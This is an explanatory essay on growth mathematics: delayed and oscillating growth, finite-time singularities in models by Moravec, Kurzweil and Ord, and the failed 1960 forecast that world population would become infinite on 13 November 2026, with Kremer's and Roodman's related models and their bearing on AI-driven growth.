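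A delay doesn't always cause lasting oscillations, either. Ruan considers a population that responds partly to its present size and partly to its past size. If the immediate response is at least as strong as the delayed one, the population returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, however long the delay. In *A Decay-Consistent Model of Population Growth and Competition with Delay*, Wolkowicz derived another delayed logistic equation, in which the delayed growth accounts for the population's losses during the delay, and proved that it has no sustained oscillations. So a critic who predicts oscillations needs to know how strongly growth responds to the limit immediately, as well as how long the rest of the response is delayed.

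### Using up the resource base

A second variable can take the place of a delay. In Williams's example of hares and lynxes, hares multiply until there are enough lynxes to reduce their numbers. The lynxes then starve, the hares recover and the cycle begins again. Near equilibrium both populations follow sinusoids, with the lynxes' peak coming after the hares'. (Williams warns against taking the famous fur-trade records of this cycle too seriously.)

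The cycle can repeat only because the hares recover. If growth permanently destroys what it depends on, there is one peak and then a decline, a pattern called overshoot and collapse. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at MIT, made it famous. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. In its standard run, industry must spend more and more of its capital extracting scarce resources. Eventually it can't replace worn-out machinery, so industrial output collapses, followed by population. When the modellers doubled the initial resources, pollution caused the collapse instead.

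A much smaller model has the same basic shape:

dA/dt = (0.10R − 0.03)A and dR/dt = −A/1,000,000.

R is the fraction of the resource that remains, and A again starts at 100. When R is 1, A grows at 7% a year. A peaks at about 24,600 around year 98, when 30% of the resource is left. The resource runs out around year 111, though it would have lasted 10,000 years at the initial rate of use. A then shrinks by 3% a year, halving every 23 years.

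The total amount used follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest when A peaks because A determines the yearly use. The same events can therefore look like a plateau on a graph of the running total and a collapse on a graph of the yearly amount.

### Waves that end in an explosion

The critique treats the forces that reverse growth as an alternative to a singularity. Ide and Sornette (2001), in *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, constructed a system that has both. Their equation is

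d²y/dt² = αv|v|^(m−1) − γy|y|^(n−1), with v = dy/dt.

The vertical bars only keep the signs right when v or y is negative. The first term is positive feedback on speed, so whatever is moving accelerates in the direction it is already going. The second is a restoring force that pulls y back towards zero.

In their stock-market application, y is the logarithm of the ratio of a share's price to the value investors consider fair. The first term represents trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising. The second represents value investors, who sell when the price is too high and buy when it is too low. Both groups tend to ignore small signals and react strongly to large ones, so Ide and Sornette make m and n larger than 1. Traders also act on past price changes, which gives the price inertia and lets it overshoot the fair value.

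With the restoring force alone, y oscillates forever. The wave is an exact sinusoid for n = 1, and for larger n, wider swings take less time. With the positive feedback alone, v reaches infinity at a finite date whenever m is above 1. When both terms act, a small disturbance turns into swings that become wider and faster, because each swing adds energy. The outcome depends on m:

- **m = 1.** In their simulation, the swings grow exponentially and come faster and faster.
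- **m between 1 and 2.** The level y itself diverges at a finite date t*. In a simulation with m = 1.3 and n = 3, the size of the swings grew roughly as 1/(t* − t)^1.5.
- **m above 2.** After a limited number of swings, y makes a final run, up or down depending on where it started. Its speed becomes infinite at t*, but y stays finite.

The accelerating swings are approximately log-periodic, meaning the intervals between peaks shrink by a roughly constant ratio. If the ratio were one half, peaks might come 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years before t*. As with Bess's ever-shorter doublings, infinitely many peaks would fit into the time before t*.

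Oscillation and explosion can therefore coexist, even when the restoring force grows stronger the further y strays. But that force does not put a ceiling on y. Ide and Sornette describe saturation, which would limit growth before the singularity, and random noise as obvious omissions from the equation. They also apply the equation to world population and to cracks in materials under stress, but not to technology, and the mathematics does not determine m or n for AI.

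In finance, analysts use log-periodic curves to look for speculative bubbles and read t* as the likely end of the bubble, not as a date when prices become infinite. *Singularity or Bust*, an undated Foresight Institute post, quotes a study in which such a model identified bubbles in the S&P 500, a US stock index, that ended in 1987, 1997, 1998 and 2000. The false-positive rate was 0.2% on data from a standard model of volatile prices. The post also credits the method with predicting the US housing bubble and a crash in Chinese shares. The method's advocates selected these successes, which don't show how often it has failed. If the same pattern appeared in AI data, it would be at least as much a warning of a crash as a sign of a technological singularity.

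### Could technology swing back?

Whether a technology can follow a wave depends on what A measures. Let A be the best capability that anyone has achieved, I the effort that people put into research, c the progress each unit of effort brings and δ the share of A lost each year. Then

dA/dt = cI − δA.

Research effort can't be negative, so if nothing is ever lost (δ is zero), A never falls, even if I swings between zero and a record high every few years. A graph of A would look like a staircase. A falls only when losses exceed what new research adds.

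The AI winters were swings in I. In the mid-1970s, and again from the late 1980s, funders became disillusioned with AI and withdrew their money. Some fields kept improving anyway. The chess computer Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988, and its successor Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Two winters are also too few to establish a regular cycle. Burg and Ausubel's six waves of chip density are better evidence, because the pace of improvement rose and fell repeatedly while density kept its gains.

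Capital spending is a better candidate for a true oscillation, because firms order chip factories and data centres based on expected demand and the new capacity arrives years later. In a market that doubles every year, k is 0.693, and Hutchinson's equation gives permanent cycles if suppliers respond to a glut more than about 2.3 years late. This figure is only illustrative, because suppliers can also cancel orders immediately, and by Ruan's result a strong enough immediate response prevents a lasting cycle. A bust would reduce the amount of computing in use if owners stopped replacing worn-out machines, but existing algorithms and chip designs would remain.

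The Foresight Institute post describes how investors could produce the upswing. Once AI becomes useful enough to attract mainstream investors, their money speeds up progress. On a logarithmic plot, the curve bends upwards from one straight line to a steeper one, and growth is faster than exponential during the bend. If investors then left, the line would become less steep again. The growth rate would have risen and fallen, but A could keep rising throughout. The post supports the idea with examples from financial markets but gives no measurements of AI investment.

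Capabilities sometimes disappear. When British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, the top speed of passenger flight fell by more than half, although engineers still knew how to build supersonic aircraft. Skills can be lost when the people who have them die or leave, governments can ban a technology, and a catastrophe could destroy factories and records together, as in Vinge's "Wheel of Time". Each adds to δ and can reverse progress once, but none would make the capability return at regular intervals.

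Rapid underlying growth also makes a reversal less likely. Suppose the logarithm of A is a straight line of slope g plus a wave of size b and period T. Then A falls during part of each cycle only if 2πb/T is greater than g. In an economy that grows at 2% a year, output falls if a ten-year cycle takes it just over 3% above and below its trend. If A doubles every year, it falls only if a ten-year cycle takes it from more than three times its trend to less than a third of it.

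## Explosion: growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

Only nonlinear feedback can take a quantity to infinity at a finite date. Suppose that doubling A makes it grow four times as fast. To double again, A has to grow by twice as much, but it does so at four times the speed. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, as in Bess's example, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

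### The hyperbola

The standard equation for feedback of adjustable strength is

dA/dt = cA^p,

where c is a fixed number and p is the feedback exponent. Doubling A multiplies the speed of growth by 2^p. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is between 0 and 1, A outpaces a straight line but eventually falls behind every exponential. If p is above 1, A follows a hyperbola.

To solve the equation for p above 1, look at 1/A^(p−1), which shrinks as A grows. Substituting this into the equation shows that it changes at the constant rate −(p − 1)c. It therefore falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, and at that point A is infinite. If A starts at A₀, this happens at

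t* = 1/((p − 1)cA₀^(p−1)).

Until then, A(t) = A₀/(1 − t/t*)^(1/(p−1)).

The expression cA₀^(p−1) is the initial percentage growth rate, so for p = 2, t* is 1 divided by that rate. If A starts out growing at 2% a year, it reaches infinity at year 50. A doubles by year 25, again by year 37.5 and again by year 43.75, and its growth rate doubles each time, from 2% to 4%, 8% and 16%. With exponential growth at a constant 2% a year, A would grow only 2.7-fold by year 50. The next table gives the same calculation for other exponents, starting at 2% a year.

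| p | First doubling | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | A is infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 34.7 | 100% | No date |
| 1.1 | Year 33.5 | 93% | Year 500 |
| 1.5 | Year 29.3 | 71% | Year 100 |
| 2 | Year 25 | 50% | Year 50 |
| 3 | Year 18.8 | 25% | Year 25 |

A forecaster would have to time the first doubling to within about a year to distinguish p = 1.1 from an exponential. Small errors in p also shift t* most when p is close to 1. If p is 1.05 instead of 1.1, t* moves from year 500 to year 1,000.

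### Adding up the time spent at each level

Real feedback need not follow a power of A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers the general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that gives the speed of growth at each level. At 50 kilometres an hour, each kilometre takes a fiftieth of an hour. In the same way, each small step dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

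t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If the total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, A reaches infinity at t*. If the total is infinite, A still passes every level eventually, but it is finite at every date. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero at every level, or A cannot grow past the point where the speed falls to zero, just as the logistic curve cannot pass its ceiling.

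The condition is easier to see if we divide A's growth into doublings. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many take forever. With p = 2, each takes half as long as the last, so the total time is finite. If the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far, successive doublings take times in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite. If the growth rate rises with the square of the number of doublings, the times are in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Their sum stays below 1.65 times the first doubling time, so A becomes infinite at a finite date.

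The logarithm of A keeps count of the doublings. The first case is therefore f(A) = A log A, and the second is f(A) = A(log A)². When dA/dt = A log A, log A itself grows exponentially. A is then an exponential of an exponential, A₀^(e^t), which mathematicians call double-exponential growth. The next table compares it with the exponential and the hyperbola for p = 2. All three start at 1 and grow at 2% a year initially. (For the double exponential, this requires the slightly altered rule dA/dt = 0.02A(1 + log A).)

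| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 5.6 | Infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 | 595 | – |
| 200 | 55 | 2 × 10^23 | – |

Ord's appendix lists many more rules. These are some of them, with constants left out:

| Speed of growth, f(A) | How A grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
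| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A log A log(log A) | e^(e^(e^t)) | No |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

Curves that reach infinity at the same date t* can have very different values shortly before it. A hundredth of a time unit before t*, A is 4.6 if dA/dt = e^A, 100 if dA/dt = A², and about 10^43 if dA/dt = A(log A)². Close enough to t*, the first curve stays below every hyperbola that reaches infinity at that date.

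Because the condition concerns the total time, fast growth at high levels can make up for slow growth at lower levels. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range of A can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up unless we assume a particular form for f.

### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Vinge's 1993 essay contained no equations, and the roboticist Hans Moravec supplied some in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). He let W be the world's knowledge and V be computer speed, and assumed that each fixed addition to W multiplies V by a fixed factor, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of people add to W at a steady pace, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dV/dt = V², which gives the hyperbola with p = 2.

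Sandberg describes another version in which people and computers work together. The equation becomes dV/dt = V + V², where the first term comes from people and the second from computers. For example, people alone might double computer speed every 18 months, with computers at first contributing 1% as much as people do. Computers would then contribute as much as people after about eight and a half years, and V would become infinite 18 months later. In this model, the time from equal contributions to infinite V is always exactly one doubling time at the human pace. Moravec's V² term, like the damping term in the critique, is too small to notice at first, but it bends the curve upwards.

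Moravec thought that V = e^W was probably far too optimistic, but many of the weaker links he tried between knowledge and speed still produced a singularity. He also discussed the equations, including powers between 1 and 2, with Vinge and Kurzweil. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he recalled his surprise that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity.

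He then found that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity in finite time. If the exponent is written as (n + 1)/n and the growing quantity x starts at 1, the solution is x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 puts the singularity at t = 1, and an exponent of 1.001 puts it at t = 1,000. As n increases, the singularity moves further into the future, but it disappears only in the limit where the exponent is exactly 1 and the solution becomes e^t.

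Next Moravec looked for growth just faster than exponential. The rule x(1 + log x) gave a double exponential with no singularity, but squaring the bracket produced one. Multiplying the first rule by a further logarithm of the logarithm gave a triple exponential, also without a singularity, and he could continue this pattern indefinitely. He wondered whether multiplying infinitely many such factors would give a rule right at the edge of a singularity. The infinite product doesn't define a rule for growth, because it is infinite for every x above 1. No function marks the exact boundary between growth with a singularity and growth without one, as Kendiukhov (2020) remarks in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*.

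Kurzweil preferred A log A. He found it hard to justify in theory why knowledge should grow in proportion to a power of itself greater than 1, and argued from the value of networks instead. He thought the internet's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n. Its total value is then proportional to n log n, well below the n² of Metcalfe's law. Ord gives a similar argument for research. If n researchers each contribute in proportion to log n, because they learn a little from one another, their combined output is proportional to n log n.

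Kurzweil's other reason was that a finite world can't produce infinite knowledge. This argument also counts against his own curve, because a finite world can't sustain unlimited growth of any kind. The double exponential in the table above multiplies A by 2 × 10^23 in 200 years. Its growth would have to slow at some point, as a hyperbola's would.

Sandberg also objects that Kurzweil's model gets its double exponential by assuming that spending on computers grows at a steady percentage rate, however much knowledge people have. If knowledge also made people richer and they spent more as a result, the model would have a finite-time singularity whenever spending rose with any positive power of knowledge. If spending rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, growth would stay finite at every date.

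Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the word "singularity", therefore has a growth curve without a mathematical singularity. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects growth rates to look essentially vertical before 2050 but adds that they "will still be finite".

The same chapter contains the figures behind Bess's example of doublings that fit into 28 years. Kurzweil wrote that people would make twenty years of progress, at the pace of 2000, in fourteen years and then another twenty in seven. But he also assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, in which case successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 rather than halving each time, so their total has no limit and progress doesn't reach infinity at a finite date.

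### The knife-edge objection

In the equation dA/dt = cA^p, growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1. If p is 0.99, A grows roughly like the hundredth power of time, and every exponential eventually overtakes it. If p is 1.01, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Economists call the p = 1 case a knife-edge, and it is awkward for anyone who treats exponential growth as the natural default. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, similarly criticized new models of economic growth for relying on exactly constant returns to capital, which he called "a very nonrobust assumption".

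The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen used the same mathematics to defend exponential growth in a 2007 paper that Sandberg discusses. They require that, in a plausible history, knowledge neither becomes infinite at a finite date nor starts from zero at a finite date in the past. A value of p above 1 breaks the first condition and a value below 1 breaks the second, which leaves only exponential growth (p = 1). Sandberg replies that a highly simplified model need not hold for all time. If it only has to hold for a few centuries, neither condition rules anything out.

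Ord replies that the knife-edge objection assumes a power law. Under that assumption, a value of p drawn at random will almost certainly not be exactly 1, and f cannot be A log A. But if nobody knows the form of f, there is some chance that it is A log A or something similar, in which case growth is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Ord admits that this zone is narrow and that growth could easily leave it if ideas become harder to find. He thinks the zone becomes much wider once a model includes the time that each round of improvement takes.

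Whether p is exactly 1 also matters less over a limited period. If growth again starts at 2% a year, after a century A has grown 7.24-fold with p = 0.99, 7.39-fold with p = 1 and 7.54-fold with p = 1.01. With p = 1.01, A becomes infinite only in year 5,000. An exponential can therefore describe a century of growth very well even if p is slightly above or below 1, so a good exponential fit doesn't show that p is exactly 1.

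### What an infinity in a model means

Physicists usually take an infinity as a sign that a theory has stopped working. *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (Hut, 2017), by an astrophysicist, gives the example of an early model of the atom in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. By the physics of the time, the electrons should have radiated away their energy and crashed into the nucleus in far less than a second, where the attraction would become infinite. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong and spent decades developing quantum theory.

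Hut says the same of the infinite density at the centre of a black hole, where "singularity" is shorthand for something that a better theory will describe. He considers predictions of a technological singularity equally mistaken, but his example is Moore's law, an exponential trend that people have extrapolated too far. An exponential forecast can be wrong without containing an infinity, so his lesson from physics applies to hyperbolic models but not to Kurzweil's exponential ones.

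An infinity can also come from the choice of measure. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite if its reliability rises to 100%, although nothing impossible has happened. Similarly, the first mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, had an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists needed decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The event horizon is also Kurzweil's preferred metaphor for the singularity.

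A theory that fails at one point can still be accurate up to that point. Sandberg points out that Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, yet people use it with great success. He would judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present. The date t* can also mark a real event. Physics Today (1997) shows a thread of liquid stretching from a tap, with a singularity exactly where and when the thread breaks. It also describes a model of bacteria that move towards a substance they produce. In the model, they gather into a clump whose density goes to infinity as 1/(t* − t). Real bacteria still form a clump, but its density is limited because they take up space.

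The science-fiction writer Gregory Benford made the opposite case in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection from 1998. He argued that "a simple resistive term" is enough to remove any singularity, and that there is always such resistance in reality, in the form of glitches and power failures. But resistance prevents a singularity only if it eventually keeps pace with the feedback. If the hyperbola with p = 2 and 2% initial growth also loses 1% of A a year, A grows at only 1% a year at first. The percentage gain from feedback rises with A while the percentage loss stays the same, so A still becomes infinite around year 69.

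Sandberg's survey includes a model of cities with this structure. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, while their upkeep grows only in proportion to their size, so the model has a finite-time singularity. The researchers who built it don't expect any city to reach it. They expect resources to run short and growth to reverse unless an innovation lifts the limit. After such an innovation, growth speeds up again towards the next crisis, and each innovation has to arrive sooner than the last.

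The date t* can remain useful even when damping removes the infinity. Suppose a ceiling K limits the same hyperbola as it limits logistic growth, so that dA/dt = cA²(1 − A/K). A then reaches half of K around year 51 if K is ten times the starting level, and around year 50.2 if K is a thousand times the starting level. Both dates are close to t* = 50. With exponential feedback and the same two ceilings, A reaches half of K at about year 110 and year 345, respectively. So if p is 2 and damping takes this form, a forecaster can predict the date of the upheaval quite well without knowing K. This contradicts the critique's conclusion that a date from a diverging equation is useless. Damping that starts much earlier would still spoil the forecast.

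Random fluctuations are a more serious problem for the date. Kendiukhov models AI that grows exponentially until it matches its human designers and hyperbolically afterwards. As an illustration, he assumes that AI had a hundredth of human ability in 2019 and doubled every 18 months. It would then match people after ten years, and its ability would become infinite a little over two years later. He regards this timeline as a lower bound, partly because chance events could delay the explosion.

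Kendiukhov also added random shocks to the hyperbolic stage, with their size proportional to A². In one set of simulations, the version without shocks exploded in period 25. With shocks, some runs exploded around periods 26, 85 and 180, and others had not exploded by period 200. Shocks that grow as fast as A² are a strong assumption, and smaller ones would change the explosion date less. He also found that large fluctuations can make hyperbolic growth look exponential.

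## The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population in *Doomsday*. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day.

### The 1960 formula

The logistic curve suits fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for the same food. Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans might be different, because humans can communicate and form coalitions until they are in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be safer and better fed, and so grow at a higher percentage rate. This gives the hyperbolic equation dN/dt = cN^p, where N is the number of people and p is greater than 1.

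To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The power 0.99 corresponds to a feedback exponent p of 2.01, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%.

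The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, so naming a day was a joke. The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and the Austrian newspaper article *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* (Tiroler Tageszeitung) points out that the 13th would also have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. But he and his colleagues were serious about wanting governments to hold population steady. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for people, which would cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. Otherwise, they wrote, our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

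They also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures available in their time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula works less well for the distant past, since it dates the first human to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### Kremer's explanation

Coalitions are a vague reason for population growth to speed up, and the economist Michael Kremer proposed a more definite one. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combined the older ideas that more people produce more inventions and that the food supply limits population. The argument has four steps, where A is the level of technology.

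1. **More people have more ideas.** Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same however many people use it. Technology therefore grows at a percentage rate of gN, where g measures how inventive each person is.
2. **Land is limited.** If people double and technology stays the same, output less than doubles. Kremer's generous estimate of land's share in production is one third, which makes income per person proportional to A/N^(1/3).
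3. **Population rises to the level that technology can support.** When income is above subsistence, population grows until income falls back. N is then proportional to A³, so technology that is 1% better eventually supports about 3% more people.
4. **The loop closes.** Population grows three times as fast as technology, at a rate of 3gN. Therefore dN/dt = 3gN², which is the hyperbola with p = 2.

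N still reaches infinity at a finite date if each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate then rises with N^(2/3), so p is 5/3.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods, starting a million years ago with 125,000 toolmaking ancestors of modern humans. Population growth averaged less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Across all the periods, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the theory requires. When he estimated the exponent p from the data, the four versions of his test gave values between 1.9 and 2.4. He advised caution about these estimates because other values fitted almost as well.

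With the slope of that line and a starting population of 5.3 billion, his table's figure for 1990, Kremer's equation reaches infinity around 2026. Kremer did not expect this to happen, and the agreement with the 13 November forecast isn't independent confirmation, since both fits use much the same population history.

His second test compared regions that rising seas separated when the ice melted around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology by 1500.

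| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | None | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while Australia's people were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer put the probability that the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance at 1 in 24.

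That evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate and soil. Kremer's model fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the differences between them. When he set g to match the Old World, his equation gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. Still, the comparison makes it harder to argue that technology sped up by itself everywhere, because then land area would have made no difference.

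### How the forecast failed

For three decades the 1960 formula underestimated the world population. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The actual figures below come from Kremer's table for 1960 and 1980, and from the UN for later years.

| Date | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
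| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | Just over 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | Just under 8 |
| July 2026 | About 480 | 8.3 |

UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who found that the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts. He says population fell behind the formula in about 1993.

The problem was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). In the 1960s population grew by 2.0% a year, faster than the formula's 1.6%. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9%. In the 1980s the actual rate was 1.8%, but the formula required 2.4%. Because the fast growth of the 1960s had built up a lead over the formula, the forecast would have seemed on track for another decade or more to anyone who compared only the totals.

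StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives the latest UN figures as 8.30 billion people on 1 July 2026 and growth of 0.83% a year. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives the bureau's own estimate for July as 8.2 billion. Population growth has been slower than even exponential growth. If the population had kept growing at the 1960s rate of 2% a year, it would now be more than 11 billion.

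Part of the explanation is biological. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told Austrian journalists that population growth had accelerated mainly because fewer people died, especially children. Once most children survived, falling mortality could add little more growth, so births would have had to rise to keep up with the formula. The formula required growth of about 14% in 2020. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the population, so more than half of them would have had to give birth that year.

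Instead, births per woman fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. The UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. Couples in most countries have voluntarily adopted something like von Foerster's peoplo-stat. According to Ediev, people surveyed almost everywhere want about two children.

The demographic transition is the change from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives. It supplied what the critique calls the damping term. Kremer shows how the feedback loop can produce this transition. His simple equation assumes that population responds to new technology immediately, but people can have only so many children. As technological progress speeds up, population can no longer keep pace, and income per person begins to rise. Extra income leads to more surviving children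 when incomes are low but fewer when they are high, partly because education lasts longer and parents' time, particularly women's, becomes more valuable. Once income passes the turning point, population growth slows, although technology can keep improving.

This differs from logistic damping, in which rabbits in a full field multiply more slowly because each has less to eat. Human population growth slowed as people became richer. A critic who expected a ceiling because food or land would run out would have correctly predicted the slowdown, but for the wrong reason. Kremer published this explanation 25 years after growth had peaked, so he did not predict the transition.

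Growth also began to slow almost six decades before t*, too early for that date to be useful. The UN projects that the population will peak at only about 3.4 times its 1960 level.

### From people to output

Richer societies may have fewer children, but they also spend more on research. That is one reason to apply the hyperbola to economic output instead of population. David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, applied it to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

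Roodman wanted to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable. His model adds a random shock to growth at every moment, and the effects carry forward because a larger economy grows faster on average. Output exploded before 3000 BC in one of his first 20 simulated histories, but in others it still hadn't exploded by AD 5000.

With randomness included, the model still predicts infinite output. When it starts from actual output in 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that the explosion never comes is 1 in 10^69. A later version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), has the same median.

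These odds hold only if the model is right. The range covers random events and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but Roodman notes that it leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure. The 5.5-year margin in 1960 left this out too. In Roodman's own checks, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths he simulated from earlier data, and the model underestimated growth again in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990 it has repeatedly overestimated growth.

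The smooth curve he draws towards 2047 reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and about 61 times as much in 2046. Those figures imply a p of about 1.56 and growth of about 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, rising to 8.5% in 2026. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Output was above the curve in 2007 and slightly below it in 2019, much as population crossed von Foerster's curve around 1993.

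Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could spike, plunge or do both. He doesn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. If the long-run pattern continues, he considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion, which "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big". In the 2026 version he compares this with a more conventional forecast, in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. He argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

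### How good are the ancient data?

World population figures for 5000 BC are estimates, since nobody took a count. For the years from 10,000 BC to 1900, Kremer relied on an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In *20 Century*, the economist Brad De Long notes that most long-run estimates are close together, which does not make them correct. One estimate for 5000 BC is about eight times the others.

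The fit depends heavily on which population estimates are used. Von Foerster's formula gives about 95 million people in the year 1, while Kremer's table gives 170 million. For the year 1000, the formula gives about 187 million and the table 265 million. The 7% error reported in 1960 therefore measured how well the curve matched the estimates the three engineers had collected, and is weak evidence of how close it was to the true population.

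Kremer answers part of this objection. He found that growth rose with population, and random errors should hide that pattern. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. He also found the pattern in three other sets of estimates, but errors that the sets share would not cancel out. Roodman's series is not a fully separate check either. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so its figures for ancient output are largely population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. Roodman's starting value, for example, is 4 million people times $400.

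A second objection is that one curve may be covering several periods in which population grew differently. The physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the data from 10,000 BC to 2023. His *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* reports that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years. Growth then gradually became faster than exponential, and turned hyperbolic only around 1700. Extrapolating this last stretch gives a singularity in 2030, according to his *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*. So the hyperbola that points to the 2020s may describe only about 250 years of history, from 1700 to the 1960s, rather than two thousand. Kremer tested for a break at the industrial revolution and found none in the full series, but did find one when he left out the data after 1960.

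The general claim that growth has sped up over history holds despite these objections, because no plausible error could explain the difference between 0.00073% and 2% a year. The evidence for one constant exponent throughout is much weaker, and a precise date depends on that exponent.

### The missing link, and AI as a replacement

Even perfect data would not have made the forecast correct. The equation treats the growth rate as a function of population alone, which worked while extra income reliably led to more surviving children. It leaves out how births respond to income. That response reversed at incomes few people had ever had before, so data from two thousand years of poverty contained very little information about the reversal. A close fit over a long period, even with a plausible mechanism, therefore did not guarantee an accurate forecast for the next few decades.

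The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in 2026, similarly blames the failure on treating temporary demographic changes as timeless laws. He gives the same warning about AI, where progress may be real and important without being bound to accelerate forever. He also warns against projecting today's falling birth rates far into the future.

Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, offers a reading of the same history that is more favourable to those who expect a singularity. He argues that the acceleration stopped because one link in Kremer's loop broke. People still have ideas and ideas still raise output, but output no longer produces more people. AI could repair the loop, because a company that earned more could buy more computers and run more AI systems on them as researchers, and their discoveries would raise its earnings again. This loop would also be much faster than the original,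 in which a new researcher takes more than twenty years to grow up.

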